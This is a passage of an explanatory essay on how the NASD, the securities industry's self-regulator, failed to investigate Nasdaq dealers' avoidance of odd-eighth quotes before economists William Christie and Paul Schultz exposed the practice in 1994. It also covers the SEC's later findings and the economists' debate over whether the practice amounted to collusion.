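# Why industry self-regulators miss misconduct by their own members: securities markets and the case of AI model review

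## How securities self-regulation works and how Nasdaq quoted prices

In the United States, private organizations do much of the everyday policing of stockbrokers and securities dealers. The industry funds these self-regulatory organizations (SROs), which write and enforce rules for their members under the supervision of a government agency. In the early 1990s, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) regulated dealers across the country under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The NASD also owned Nasdaq, then the second largest stock market in the United States.

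By 1990 the NASD knew that dealers on Nasdaq avoided certain prices, a habit that often made trading more expensive for investors. It had the trading records and a market surveillance department, and federal law required it to enforce the rules, but it did not investigate. Two outside economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, found the pattern in 1994 with less information, since they had no data on the gap between each dealer's own buying and selling prices. The SEC opened a formal inquiry that fall and reported in August 1996 that the NASD had failed in its legal duty as a regulator. The NASD agreed to the report's release without admitting or denying its findings.

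### A private body with a public duty

Stock exchanges were writing rules for their own members more than a century before any federal agency supervised them. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 made them register with the SEC and act as SROs. Dealers who traded "over the counter", meaning off an exchange, still had no SRO. They had tried policing themselves under a New Deal law that gave industry codes legal force, until the Supreme Court struck it down in 1935. According to the SEC Historical Society's *The Institution of Experience*, the dealers' trade group and the SEC then worked out a replacement, which became law in June 1938 as the Maloney Act. The NASD registered under it on August 7, 1939, and 2,616 firms had joined by the end of that year.

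The act's provisions, as they now stand in the U.S. Code, set conditions that an association of dealers must meet before the SEC may register it. The association must be able to enforce the securities laws and its own rules against its members, and to discipline them with penalties ranging from censure and fines to expulsion. Its rules must protect investors and the public, and they may not fix minimum profits or set commission rates. It must also have rules that promote "fair and informative quotations" and prevent fictitious or misleading ones, a condition that bears directly on Nasdaq.

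The same list gives members a good deal of power over the body that polices them. They help fund it through dues and fees, as do companies and others that use its facilities. They are also entitled to fair representation in choosing its directors and running its affairs, while issuers and investors are guaranteed only one seat on the board.

Dealers also had a commercial reason to join the NASD. Members could trade with one another at wholesale prices while outsiders paid retail, an arrangement that the SEC Historical Society describes as a cartel with government approval. But in 1945 the SEC ruled that the NASD had no authority to enforce agreements on minimum prices. In 1983 Congress made membership effectively compulsory for every firm that did not trade solely on an exchange.

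For the NASD's first decades, unpaid officers and committee members ran its fourteen districts. According to the SEC Historical Society, some districts had no full-time examiners until 1962, and the NASD had no paid president until 1964. It hired professional staff during the 1960s and 1970s, but committees of members still decided which disciplinary cases went ahead in the 1990s.

The SEC's powers over an SRO are set out in a separate part of the U.S. Code, *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations*. An SRO must file its rule changes with the SEC, and most need approval before they take effect. The SEC can also rewrite an SRO's rules on its own initiative. When an SRO punishes a member, the SEC can review the penalty and uphold, reduce or cancel it.

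That last power covers only actions the SRO has taken: a final penalty, a refusal of membership, or a denial of access to its services. It does not cover cases the SRO never opens, and it lets the SEC reduce a penalty but not increase it. These review provisions protect members from an overbearing SRO. A different provision addresses SROs that do too little, by requiring every SRO to enforce the rules against its members "absent reasonable justification or excuse". If the SEC finds, after notice and a chance for a hearing, that an SRO has failed to do so, it can censure the SRO, limit its activities, suspend it for up to twelve months or revoke its registration. It can also remove individual officers and directors. The SEC can suspend or expel a member firm directly, too.

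In an order that accompanied its 1996 report, the SEC (1996) used this provision to censure the NASD and require it to carry out a list of reforms. Revoking the NASD's registration would have been hard because no other association registered under the 1938 provisions until 2001, so no other body could take over its members.

### The case for letting an industry police itself

Maloney set out the supporters' case on August 22, 1939, two weeks after the NASD registered, at a San Francisco lunch for securities dealers, the people he hoped would do the work. He flattered them, but his argument was serious. Maloney (1939), in *Regulation of the Over-the-Counter Security Markets*, held that "corruption from within, so far as possible, should be prevented from within". He argued that dealers knew their highly technical business, and that their association could write simpler and more exact rules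 than an agency tied to rigid legal forms. He thought criminal law could stop proven abuses but do little to raise standards above the legal minimum, which a professional body could do. The SEC would keep a residual role, dealing with the fringe that respected only the criminal law and with problems the industry could not handle.

Congress chose self-regulation partly because of cost. The SEC's *Concept Release Concerning Self-Regulation*, a 2004 review of the whole system, quotes the reasons Congress gave in 1938. Direct regulation would have meant a much larger SEC with more branch offices, a large rise in public spending, and "minute, detailed, and rigid regulation of business conduct by law". Congress reconsidered the question in 1975 and kept the system, though it acknowledged that SROs had not always performed as it had hoped.

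The other standard argument for self-regulation is speed, because people who work in a market should notice a problem early and know what to do about it. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, recommends an SRO for AI developers partly because an industry can write rules faster and with more expertise than an agency can. Thomas concedes that Congress could give an ordinary agency the same advantages, including industry funding and freedom from civil service pay scales, but says it never has.

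The objection to self-regulation is that an SRO has a conflict of interest, because it serves its members and also has to punish them. The SEC has never denied this. In the 2004 review, it warned that the conflict can lead to fewer rules, badly aimed rules and weak enforcement. Dependence on one member's fees can make the conflict worse. At one exchange, the NSX, a single member accounted for about 47% of transaction charges in 2003. A major SEC study of the early 1960s had already concluded that SROs tend to protect their member firms and that their regulatory work weakens unless the SEC keeps pressing them. The 2004 review nonetheless concluded that the system had, on the whole, served investors well.

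Both sides can be right about the same organization, because close knowledge of a market helps a regulator find misconduct, while close ties to the firms in it give the regulator reasons to leave the misconduct alone. In his speech, Maloney expected trouble from "the careless or the greedy few" and assumed the respectable majority would keep them in line. But on Nasdaq most dealers followed the questionable practice, and those who broke with it got angry telephone calls.

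### Bids, asks and spreads

Nasdaq's structure explains why dealers would object to a competitor's prices. On the New York Stock Exchange, one designated firm, the specialist, oversaw trading in each stock on a central floor. Nasdaq was a dealer market with no floor. Several competing firms, called market makers, stood ready to buy and sell the same stock and displayed their prices on a shared electronic system. Every stock needed at least two market makers. The average stock had eleven, and some of the busiest had fifty or more.

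A market maker displays two prices: a bid, at which it will buy, and a higher ask, at which it will sell. The gap between them is the dealer spread. It is part of what the firm earns for being available, since buyers and sellers rarely turn up at the same moment wanting the same number of shares. The system also picks out the highest bid and the lowest ask from among all the market makers in a stock. The gap between those two prices is the inside spread. The SEC illustrated the difference with three market makers in one stock:

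| | Bid | Ask | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market maker A | $20 | $20 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Market maker B | $20 1/4 | $21 | 3/4 |
| Market maker C | $20 1/2 | $21 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Best prices (inside quotes) | $20 1/2 (from C) | $20 3/4 (from A) | 1/4 |

Each firm has a dealer spread of 75 cents, but the inside spread is only 25 cents because the firms set their prices at different levels. A dealer bids high when it wants to add to its holdings and asks less when it wants to sell.

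The inside spread mattered to small investors because people trading 1,000 shares or fewer generally took the prices on the screen. Someone who bought 1,000 shares at $20 3/4 and immediately sold them at $20 1/2 would lose $250, before any commission. If the inside spread were an eighth of a dollar, the loss would be $125. Big institutions could often negotiate better prices than those displayed, although they usually bargained from the displayed prices.

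Suppose a customer of market maker B wants to buy. B's own ask is $21, but market makers generally filled such orders themselves at the best displayed ask, here A's $20 3/4, so B could keep the business without offering the best price. Some market makers also paid brokers to send them orders. In the SEC's example, a firm pays two cents a share and keeps the rest of the inside spread, which here would be 23 cents. Quoting a better price did little to bring in more orders, because they were already going to whichever firm had the relationship or had paid for them.

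Narrowing the spread, however, cost every other dealer money. If C raises its bid by an eighth, to $20 5/8, the inside spread falls by half, and A and B have to pay their own selling customers an eighth more per share. Because each firm's income depended on the quotes its competitors displayed, all of them had a reason to discourage anyone who narrowed the spread.

Congress and the SEC placed trading restrictions on exchange specialists that they did not place on over-the-counter dealers. They expected competition among several dealers in each stock to keep spreads narrow and make collusion difficult, so they relied on it in place of some regulation.

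### Why prices moved in eighths

American stock prices moved in steps of an eighth of a dollar, or 12.5 cents, from the earliest days of the markets. The SEC Historical Society's *Transformation & Regulation* connects the custom to the Spanish dollar, which people sometimes split into "pieces of eight". Nasdaq allowed sixteenths and smaller steps for stocks under $10, but for most others the eighth was the smallest step, so the narrowest possible inside spread was 12.5 cents.

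Prices ending in 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 or 7/8 are odd-eighth quotes. Whole dollars and prices ending in 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4 are even eighths, since those fractions equal 2/8, 4/8 and 6/8. If every market maker in a stock avoids odd eighths, all bids and asks are in multiples of 25 cents, and the inside spread cannot go below 25 cents however many dealers compete. In the example above, C could not bid $20 5/8. Avoiding odd eighths was the pricing convention on Nasdaq that the NASD knew about and left alone.

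American stock markets quoted prices in fractions until early 2001, when they changed to decimal prices with a minimum step of one cent. Spreads then fell substantially, according to *Securities Markets* (2005), a study by the GAO, Congress's audit agency. The larger minimum step had therefore been costing small investors money even where nobody was avoiding any prices.

### Four stages of detection

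A regulator punishes misconduct in four stages. It receives a signal, such as a complaint, a news story or an odd pattern in the trading data. It then opens an inquiry, finds that someone broke a rule, and imposes a sanction. A case can stop at any of these stages, so "missed" can mean that the regulator never saw the misconduct, saw signs of it but didn't inquire, or inquired but punished nobody.

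The Nasdaq case passed the first stage more than once. In June 1990 an NASD committee discussed the pricing convention with staff from the legal, market surveillance and market operations departments present. In June 1992 a senior executive described the convention's main features in a memo to top management. Neither the discussion nor the memo led to an inquiry. The SEC found that the NASD had not used its surveillance and enforcement resources to investigate the market makers' conduct.

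Even if the staff had looked, they could not have started a disciplinary case without permission from a committee made up mainly of people from member firms. The SEC compared these committees to grand juries, which decide whether criminal prosecutions in the United States may go ahead. District committees of the same kind also decided contested cases and approved settlements, so the industry could block cases and influence their outcomes.

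Better data and more surveillance staff help a regulator that cannot see what its members are doing. They help much less when the regulator already knows and the problem is who decides whether to open a case. Counts of fines and expulsions, the usual public evidence, cannot distinguish these situations, because an SRO that punishes few members may have honest members, poor surveillance or a committee that turns cases down. What the NASD's committees and executives had known about the pricing convention became public after the SEC collected their documents and took their testimony.

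## The even-eighths convention and the warnings the NASD set aside, 1963 to 1994

Thirty years before the Nasdaq case, the SEC already had reason to doubt that competing dealers would keep one another honest. Its Special Study of the early 1960s examined over-the-counter trading, which dealers then did by telephone and later on Nasdaq's screens. The study's chapter on the subject, *Over-the-Counter Markets* (1963), gave the theory of competition some support. In a sample of stocks, the gap between the best bid and the best offer was under 2% for 15 of the 20 stocks with more than ten dealers, and at least 10% for 18 of the 42 stocks with only one or two.

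But traders also told the SEC's staff how they helped each other. They warned friends that a seller was coming, talked one another out of high quotes, and stayed out of a stock for a few days as a favor to another firm. They called this "holding hands", and one large firm said it varied "from a little pat to a very strong handclasp". At the extreme, apparent competitors shared profits and losses in an undisclosed joint account. The staff did not try to measure how common any of this was. They concluded that it could produce "an appearance of competition that may not always accord with reality", and that rules suited to a competitive market might not work in such a market.

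Dealers seldom reported each other, either. One abuse was "backing away", in which a dealer quotes a price and then refuses to trade at it. Several firms told the staff that this happened disturbingly often, yet the NASD received few formal complaints, apparently because dealers did not like to turn in other dealers. The NASD blamed the problem on misunderstanding and careless phrasing, and had no program to deal with it.

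When the SEC (1963) released the study's chapters on the markets that July, it noted that over-the-counter trading had fewer controls than the main exchanges and appeared to have greater problems. The SEC later concentrated on giving investors better information, through measures such as public display of the best bid and offer in each stock, a duty to honor quotes, and prompt trade reports. None of these measures stopped dealers from agreeing, explicitly or tacitly, to avoid certain prices.

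### A convention in two parts

Traders described the convention in testimony to the SEC and the Justice Department in the mid-1990s. The Department's *United States v. Alex. Brown & Sons, Inc., et al.* (1996), an antitrust case against twenty-four market-making firms, set out its two parts. A market maker whose dealer spread in a stock was 3/4 of a dollar or more quoted that stock only in even eighths. A market maker with a narrower spread could also use odd eighths.

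The first part kept the inside spread from falling below 25 cents. The second part offered a way around that limit, but using it meant taking more risk. Suppose market maker C, which in the earlier example bids $20 1/2 and asks $21 1/4, wants to raise its bid by an eighth to $20 5/8. If it changes only its bid, its dealer spread becomes 5/8, a width that dealers avoided because it left unclear whether the stock moved in eighths or quarters. Dealers normally went straight from 3/4 to 1/2, so C would also have to cut its ask to $21 1/8. One trader testified that he used to call offenders and tell them to do this. A half-dollar spread carries more risk because the firm is more likely to have to sell when it wants to buy, or to take on more stock than it wants. The convention therefore made a firm accept extra risk on both of its prices in order to improve one of them by 12.5 cents.

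The SEC checked the traders' account against more than 18 million quote changes, and the data supported it. Nasdaq's top tier had more than 1,900 domestic stocks priced above $10. Before late May 1994, over 90% of them fitted the convention, and dealers quoted about 78% of them in even eighths. Dealer spreads of 5/8 and 3/4 appeared together in the same stock less than 0.8% of the time.

On a $20 stock, the $250 loss in the earlier example is about 1.2% of the amount invested, compared with 0.6% for the $125 loss at half the spread. In May 1994, more than 90% of customer trades under 1,000 shares and almost 60% of trades of 5,000 shares or more took place at the inside quotes.

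Some Nasdaq stocks would have had a quarter-point spread anyway, so the extra $125 did not apply to every stock. The SEC accepted that a quarter could be the right spread for a particular stock if dealers arrived at it independently. It objected to a practice that ruled out anything narrower, and found no valid economic justification for it. A trader with 35 years' experience told the SEC that economically "there was no earthly good reason" for the practice, then explained that a quarter-point profit on a trade made up for a multitude of sins. In late May 1994, when a few firms had begun to narrow their spreads, another trader described the personal loss on tape: "If you make 600 a month, you gonna make 400 a month."

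### How dealers kept it up without an agreement

Nobody seems to know how the convention began. The Department of Justice took more than 225 depositions, and its staff listened to about 4,500 hours of recorded telephone calls. Witnesses said the practice was at least thirty years old, but none could say how or exactly when it started. The department found no evidence that the firms had ever met and expressly agreed to it.

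Senior traders taught the convention to new ones as part of the job and presented it as good manners. Traders called it an "ethic" or a "tradition", and had a derogatory name, a "Chinese market", for the quotes of a dealer who used odd eighths with a spread of 3/4 or more. In 1989 the newsletter of the Security Traders Association of New York mistakenly reported that a speaker had called making such a market "clearly ethical". The association published a correction with the word "UNETHICAL" in capitals.

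The Nasdaq screen made enforcement easy, because every dealer could see every other dealer's quotes as soon as they changed. Someone who used an odd eighth might get a phone call within minutes. Some callers asked in a friendly way whether the quote was a mistake. Others were hostile, and the Department of Justice gave "You're spoiling it for everybody" as a typical line. Sometimes, when one firm narrowed a spread from a quarter to an eighth, anonymous callers put on accents and ordered Chinese food. A trader told the SEC that he had given in to such calls as a junior because he "wanted to be accepted".

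Refusals to trade did more damage. Market makers relied on each other for orders, information and help in selling unwanted stock, so a firm that others dealt with last lost business. The SEC found, though, that the threat of harassment was generally enough to make firms follow the convention. When firms comply, there are few incidents to report, which makes the practice harder to detect.

Dealers also expected anyone who set a new best price to trade between 2,000 and 5,000 shares at it, although the NASD required 1,000 at most. This custom raised the cost of narrowing a spread still further and gave callers another explanation to offer. When two dealers harassed a firm in 1994 for putting an odd-eighth quote on Intel, they said they were upset only because the firm would trade no more than 1,000 shares.

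Dealers who needed an odd-eighth price could use one privately on Instinet, an electronic trading system open to dealers and large institutions but closed to individual investors. A bid placed there did not change the best bid on Nasdaq. In one recorded call, a broker asked a market maker to show an odd-eighth quote on Nasdaq. The market maker refused, saying it would make a "Chinese market", and told the broker that his price was on Instinet instead. According to the SEC, Instinet made the convention easier to keep because firms could trade there at better prices without improving the prices the public received.

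### A rival's letter and a committee's answer

The first warning in the record came from a competitor, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE). In August 1989 it wrote to a Nasdaq-listed company, arguing that spreads were wider on Nasdaq stocks than on comparable NYSE stocks and urging the company to move. The letter was a sales pitch, so the NASD could reasonably have discounted it.

The NASD's own Trading Committee discussed the letter on June 27, 1990, and its members' remarks were harder to discount. Seven of the nine members present came from market-making firms. One urged dealers to narrow their spreads or risk losing "clients" and "product". Another described the "ethic" of not closing spreads. Two more said that large firms would call a firm that tried to narrow a spread and ask why. The committee and the NASD staff present therefore heard about the convention, how it was enforced and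 how it affected prices.

The committee decided it would be unwise to "legislate" spreads. It considered the ethic an "internal" matter for the Security Traders Association of New York, which had told its members the year before that breaking the convention was unethical. The SEC later remarked that this left the problem with the people with the least incentive to solve it.

From 1990, some traders on the board of the national Security Traders Association encouraged firms to narrow their spreads voluntarily, but they had almost no success until mid-1994. Some market makers told one board member they were unwilling because they feared the telephone calls that would follow. Appeals to individual firms could not work while each firm expected the others to punish it. The trade association had no power to discipline anyone for harassment, but the NASD did.

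### The memo of June 1992

Two years later the NASD made narrowing spreads a corporate goal and assigned a senior executive to work out why spreads were wide. He consulted a subcommittee whose members all represented market-making firms. At a meeting in March 1992, the subcommittee discussed the quoting patterns and the intimidation. On June 30 he set out his conclusions in a memo that went to most of the NASD's senior officers.

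He calculated that the average inside spread had risen 63%, from $0.226 in early 1989 to $0.369 in May 1992. His reasons included payments for orders, the growth of private trading systems, the stigma attached to unusual quotes, and the way stocks got stuck in one increment. He observed that Apple always moved in quarters while MCI moved in eighths, and asked, "What's the difference?"

He wrote that he had no hard evidence of peer pressure, only anecdotes, but that "enough people have said it for me to believe it to be true". He recommended that the NASD support firms that competed on price and make clear that coercing other firms over their prices violated fair trade practices.

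Senior managers met in July to discuss the memo. They asked for specific instances of harassment, and nobody gave them any. The NASD then dropped the matter, and its witnesses later told the SEC that it did so because it had no specific incidents. The SEC replied that a regulator with this information had a duty to investigate.

The memo led to a different project. On July 31 the same executive recommended, for tactical reasons, that the NASD pursue only one of his proposals for the time being, which concerned the Small Order Execution System (SOES). SOES automatically filled small customer orders at the best quoted price, and market makers hated it because fast traders used it to trade at their old quotes before they could update them. The NASD would let market makers decline these orders and, to win the SEC's approval, would also give customers' price-limited orders a better chance of being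 matched with one another. The plan gave market makers something they badly wanted but did not address their quoting habits or the telephone calls.

The NASD's theory was that losses to SOES traders forced dealers to quote wide spreads. Economists have argued over whether those traders also prompted the convention itself, which the SEC Historical Society describes as hotly contested. The testimony that the convention was at least thirty years old makes it hard to see how a system from the 1980s could have created it, though SOES may have given dealers another reason to keep it. Temporary rules introduced in January 1994 came close to testing the NASD's theory. They cut the largest SOES order from 1,000 shares to 500 and reduced from 5,000 shares to 1,000 the amount a market maker had to trade before it could revise its quote. The NASD had proposed the changes on the ground that spreads would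 narrow, but they did not, as one of its officers pointed out to traders that May.

### More warnings, 1992 to early 1994

In December 1992 the American Stock Exchange, another rival, wrote to the SEC alleging that Nasdaq spreads almost never changed. The exchange said dealers were afraid that if they narrowed a spread, other dealers would stop helping them unload risky positions. The SEC, a government agency, had therefore been warned directly, but it did not open its formal inquiry until the fall of 1994. In its 1996 report, the SEC acknowledged that it shared responsibility for overseeing the market.

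On August 16, 1993, the magazine *Forbes* published "Fun and Games on Nasdaq", which reported that dealers were reluctant to narrow spreads and that those who did received calls from people complaining. NASD managers criticized the article for what they saw as inaccuracies. The 1992 memo's author sent his own comments to executive management and wrote of the calls, "I believe this to be true." As with the memo, the NASD did not investigate the calls further.

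Late that year the NASD surveyed large institutional investors about Nasdaq. Staff showed slides of some answers to senior managers and the Trading Committee. One investor had a sense that "dealers collude and share information that we don't see". Another thought market makers looked after their own accounts first, then their broker friends, and customers last. Such impressions are weak evidence of collusion, but these came from professional customers who gave them as a reason for trading elsewhere, and they matched what the NASD had heard from dealers in 1990 and from its own executive in 1992. The SEC found that the NASD took no action on the survey answers. At about the same time the NASD received a draft of Christie and Schultz's study, and its conclusions worried the organization.

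### Wide spreads as a business problem

The NASD worried about spreads throughout these years because companies unhappy with wide spreads might leave for the NYSE. A rival's sales letter prompted the 1990 discussion. Some NASD witnesses testified that the 1992 project was mainly to save investors money, but the SEC judged from the evidence as a whole that the main concern was losing listings. On May 24, 1994, two days before newspapers reported on Christie and Schultz's work, NASD officers were still raising that concern with about a hundred traders at the offices of the investment bank Bear Stearns. They showed slides of large stocks with wide spreads and warned that dealers would lose trading revenue if the companies left. When someone in the audience brought up intimidation, an officer said that it violated NASD rules.

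Spending reflected the same concern. Annual marketing costs at the NASD and Nasdaq rose from about $24 million to $43 million between 1992 and 1994, while the share of staff working in regulation fell from 37.7% to 35.7%.

The NASD owned a market as well as policing its members, and it kept treating wide spreads as a business problem to be solved by persuasion or a better trading system. Treating them as possible misconduct would have meant having investigators ask firms about their calls and compare their quotes.

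### The excess spread rule

One of its remedies was a change to the excess spread rule. Under the new version, no market maker's dealer spread in a stock could exceed 125% of the average of the three narrowest dealer spreads in that stock. The NASD wanted to stop firms from posting quotes so wide that they collected orders at little risk, and it hoped to push spreads down. The arithmetic, for quotes in eighths, runs as follows:

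| Three narrowest dealer spreads | Average | Cap (125%) | Widest spread allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4, 3/4, 3/4 | 75.0 cents | 93.8 cents | 7/8 |
| 1/2, 3/4, 3/4 | 66.7 cents | 83.3 cents | 3/4 |
| 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 50.0 cents | 62.5 cents | 5/8 |
| 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 | 50.0 cents | 62.5 cents | 5/8 |
| 5/8, 5/8, 5/8 | 62.5 cents | 78.1 cents | 3/4 |

If every firm quotes a spread of 3/4, all of them comply with both the rule and the convention, so the rule did nothing to stop firms from avoiding odd eighths. If one firm cuts its spread to 1/2, the others can stay at 3/4. But if two more follow it, nobody can quote 3/4 any longer, including the firm that moved first. The SEC saw that this could keep spreads wide in two ways. A firm might not risk narrowing its spread if it could not widen it again, and its competitors had a new reason to stop it, since they might have to narrow theirs too.

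Trading in McCaw Cellular on April 8, 1994, shows the second effect. One firm was quoting a spread of 1/2 and the rest 3/4 or more when another firm cut its spread to 1/4, which forced those still at 3/4 or more to come down to 5/8 or less. Three market makers soon tried to reverse the change by quoting 5/8, apparently hoping the others would join them, because a market at 5/8 could lawfully widen to 3/4 again. Two of them discussed the plan in a recorded call. The plan failed because too many firms stayed at 1/2.

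The same episode shows the rule working as the NASD intended, since it forced reluctant firms to narrow their spreads. The rule could speed up a narrowing that had already begun, but it could also make dealers keener to prevent one from beginning, and the SEC did not measure which effect was larger. The NASD had known about the even-eighths convention since 1990, and its Market Surveillance Department, which was responsible for catching misconduct, warned in its 1993/1994 business plan that the new policy "may lead to collusion amongst firms to widen spreads".

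Detection failed at the second stage, when the NASD repeatedly received the signal and nobody opened an inquiry. Management said it had no specific incidents, but this was a weak reason. The Special Study had found in 1963 that dealers rarely reported each other, and firms afraid of a telephone call were unlikely to put their names to a complaint. The NASD did not need complaints, because Nasdaq's own records of quote changes contained the pattern. The SEC later used those records to check the traders' testimony.

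## How two economists found the pattern in 1994, and whether it was collusion

Academic researchers could also get Nasdaq's quotes from databases outside the NASD. William Christie of Vanderbilt University and Paul Schultz of Ohio State University compared the 1991 quotes for 100 actively traded Nasdaq stocks with those for 100 stocks on the New York and American exchanges. The two groups had similar share prices and market values, according to Eisenbeiss (2002), whose thesis reproduces Christie and Schultz's charts.

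### Seventy stocks without odd eighths

If dealers paid no attention to the fraction, about half of all quotes would end in an odd eighth. On the two exchanges, about 45% did. On Nasdaq, odd eighths were almost absent from 70 of the 100 stocks, including Apple Computer and Lotus Development. In most of the other 30, they made up about half of the quotes. Godek (1996), in *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes*, disputed the study's conclusion but found the same split across nearly 2,500 Nasdaq stocks.

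The split between stocks was more telling than the average. A preference for round numbers should be stronger in some stocks than in others, with many in between, but very few of the 100 stocks fell in between. The average alone would have hidden this, because odd eighths in roughly 15% of quotes could reflect a strong preference for round numbers.

Christie and Schultz looked for innocent explanations. The economist Lawrence Harris had argued in 1991 that traders keep to a coarse set of prices because bargaining goes faster with fewer possible prices. Christie and Schultz rejected this as an explanation for what they saw. They also considered whether some stocks cost dealers more to handle, and tested this with a logistic regression, which estimated the probability that a stock belonged to one group or the other from its price, trading volume, volatility and market value. If costs explained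 the split, the regression should have sorted the stocks correctly, but in their sample it did not.

That left implicit collusion, in which firms keep prices up through a shared understanding, without an explicit agreement. Christie and Schultz had reached this conclusion by elimination, so it could be wrong if they had missed an alternative. When the Los Angeles Times broke the story on May 26, 1994, in *Study Suggests Collusion Among Brokerage Firms*, they said they had no conclusive proof but were "unable to offer any other plausible explanation". They had found the same pattern in data for early 1994, and had noticed that when an odd-eighth quote did appear in one of these stocks, it typically vanished in less than two minutes.

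### The last week of May 1994

Two days before the newspapers reported the story, the Security Traders Association held the meeting at Bear Stearns where NASD officers showed slides of wide spreads. According to the SEC, the association's president opened by warning traders that if they did not narrow spreads themselves, the NASD, the SEC or Congress would make them. He quoted from Christie and Schultz's study. The slides covered Microsoft, Amgen, Apple, Cisco and Wellfleet, the five stocks in which dealers began to narrow spreads that week.

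Christie, Harris and Schultz (1994), in *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, found that dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft sharply increased their use of odd eighths on May 27, and that the average inside spread fell by nearly half. The average effective spread, which reflects the prices at which people actually traded, also fell by nearly half. Apple followed on the next trading day. In Apple and Microsoft, where the researchers had quotes from individual dealers, virtually all of the dealers changed together.

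The cost of dealing in Microsoft shares is unlikely to have halved overnight, which suggests that the old spread was wider than it needed to be. Godek objected that companies facing antitrust suits tend to cut their prices, even when courts later clear them. Investors did file the first class actions against market makers on May 27.

It is also hard to say how much of the change the newspapers caused. In taped calls, traders credited both the press reports and the Bear Stearns meeting. The head trader at the first firm to narrow its spread in Apple testified that he did so because of the issues raised at the meeting. He had also called the trader at the firm that first narrowed its spread in Microsoft and told him that if that firm could set an example in Microsoft, he could set one in Apple. Traders at the Microsoft firm attributed their change to a stock split the week before.

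The dealers probably moved in unison for a mechanical reason as well. At least three firms cut their dealer spreads to 1/2 in Microsoft, Amgen and Cisco, and under the excess spread rule no other dealer could then quote a spread wider than 5/8. Firms that wanted to stay at 3/4 had to narrow their spreads whether or not they had agreed to anything.

Many dealers did want to keep spreads wide. Dealers sent complaints over SelectNet, the NASD's own electronic order system, including "NotFunny" and "Howbout 64s". One trader started using odd eighths in Cisco to get back at the firm he blamed for narrowing the spread in Microsoft, and three more firms cut their Cisco spreads within three minutes. The head trader at another firm said he would not start narrowing spreads himself: "We might as well milk it for as long as we can". His remark suggests that the spread did more than cover costs.

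Christie and Schultz (1995), in *Policy Watch*, wrote that the dealers abandoned the practice once it was disclosed. This was true of a few famous stocks, but the rest of the market took much longer. Godek counted how many of 2,182 Nasdaq stocks had odd eighths in more than a quarter of their quotes each month. His counts give these rates of change:

| Period | Stocks at start | Stocks at end | Average rise per month |
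|---|---|---|---|
| May 1993 to May 1994 | 705 | 811 | 9 |
| May to September 1994 | 811 | 890 | 20 |
| September to December 1994 | 890 | 1,005 | 38 |

Godek concluded that the market was stable and that the study had not substantially affected it. He was right that nothing unusual happened across the market in June. But the monthly rise doubled over the summer and nearly doubled again in the fall, when newspapers reported a Justice Department investigation and the Los Angeles Times ran a six-part series on Nasdaq. The SEC found a similar change using its own measure. More than 80% of domestic stocks in Nasdaq's top tier followed the pricing convention before October 1994, and about 68% did by July 1995. One news story could affect the stocks it named, but the wider change came as investigations and lawsuits made the practice risky.

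### The NASD's reply

Richard Ketchum, the NASD's chief operating officer, told the Los Angeles Times that the study was "irresponsible" and said "we believe it is slanderous". He did not dispute that the stocks almost never traded at spreads below 25 cents. He cited an Australian study in which spreads seemed to settle naturally at a quarter, and said that many Nasdaq stocks were more volatile and more thinly traded than those on the exchanges. He added that dealers might quote wide spreads so they could fill a customer's whole order at the posted price. These are fair points about Nasdaq in general, but thin trading is a poor explanation for Apple's spreads, and Christie and Schultz had chosen actively traded stocks.

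Vanderbilt University's *Even Eighths Seemed Odd*, a later profile of Christie, reports that Nasdaq's chief executive, Joe Hardiman, also left an angry telephone message for Hans Stoll, who ran the university's Financial Markets Research Center. Stoll explained that "implicit collusion" was a technical term. Nasdaq had taken part in the center's work but withdrew for a time.

The NASD then set out to discredit the study. Its staff economists wrote a rebuttal, and it commissioned more from outside economists. An internal memo of April 1995 praised the outside economists for attacking the study and called them "our surrogates". The NASD had found no anticompetitive practices on Nasdaq because it had not investigated, but a senior officer who had read the 1992 memo on peer pressure wrote to market makers that neither the NASD nor the SEC had ever found any.

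Some of the NASD's research practices made any favorable result hard to trust. According to the SEC, NASD staff sometimes did preliminary work to see how a study was likely to come out before hiring an outside economist to do it. One contract, for research on the trading costs of individuals and institutions, let the NASD block publication by paying the economist another $1,000. According to an internal memo, the reason was that "poor results" might bring bad publicity. The SEC concluded that by June 1994 the NASD should have recognized that Christie and Schultz's concerns were well founded.

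### The case against collusion

The NASD's motives do not show that the study's critics were wrong, and some economists had serious theoretical doubts about it. The Financial Economists Roundtable, a group of senior finance scholars, was skeptical that Nasdaq dealers could sustain effective collusion. Cartels tend to fall apart because each member gains by undercutting the others and because high profits attract newcomers. Benston (2007), in *Did NASDAQ market makers successfully collude to increase spreads?*, pointed out that any of more than 500 firms could start making a market in any Nasdaq stock on two days' notice.

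Allan Kleidon and Robert Willig, like other critics, offered an alternative explanation in 1995. They argued that Nasdaq stocks were costly to deal in, so spreads would be wide even under competition. People tend to use round prices when spreads are wide, which would explain the missing odd eighths. They also found that most of the 70 stocks in Christie and Schultz's group did not react to the publicity in May as Microsoft and Apple had.

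Godek blamed preference trading, the custom of sending orders to a favored market maker that matches the best displayed price. He argued that a firm that narrowed the spread might even lose orders, because its competitors did not want to encourage narrower spreads and could pass over its quote. Each firm could therefore decide on its own that a better price was not worth posting.

This is a good explanation for wide spreads but a weaker one for missing odd eighths, and Godek's own algebra helps to show why. Let γ be the share of inside spreads that are a multiple of 25 cents, and let θ be the share of those spreads whose two prices both fall on even eighths. Any other spread has one even and one odd price, so it adds equally to both sides. The gap between the share of even prices and the share of odd prices is therefore

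δ = γθ − γ(1 − θ) = 2γ(θ − ½).

Suppose every spread is a quarter, so that γ = 1. If dealers have no preference between odd and even eighths, θ is one half, δ is zero, and odd eighths are as common as even ones, because a quarter-point spread can run from $20 1/8 to $20 3/8 as easily as from $20 1/4 to $20 1/2. Preference trading can push γ toward one, but something else has to push θ toward one.

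Godek answered that the same thing happened on the New York Stock Exchange, where the few stocks that mostly had such spreads also had mostly even-eighth prices. The SEC replied that the almost total avoidance of odd eighths on Nasdaq went beyond the clustering in other financial markets.

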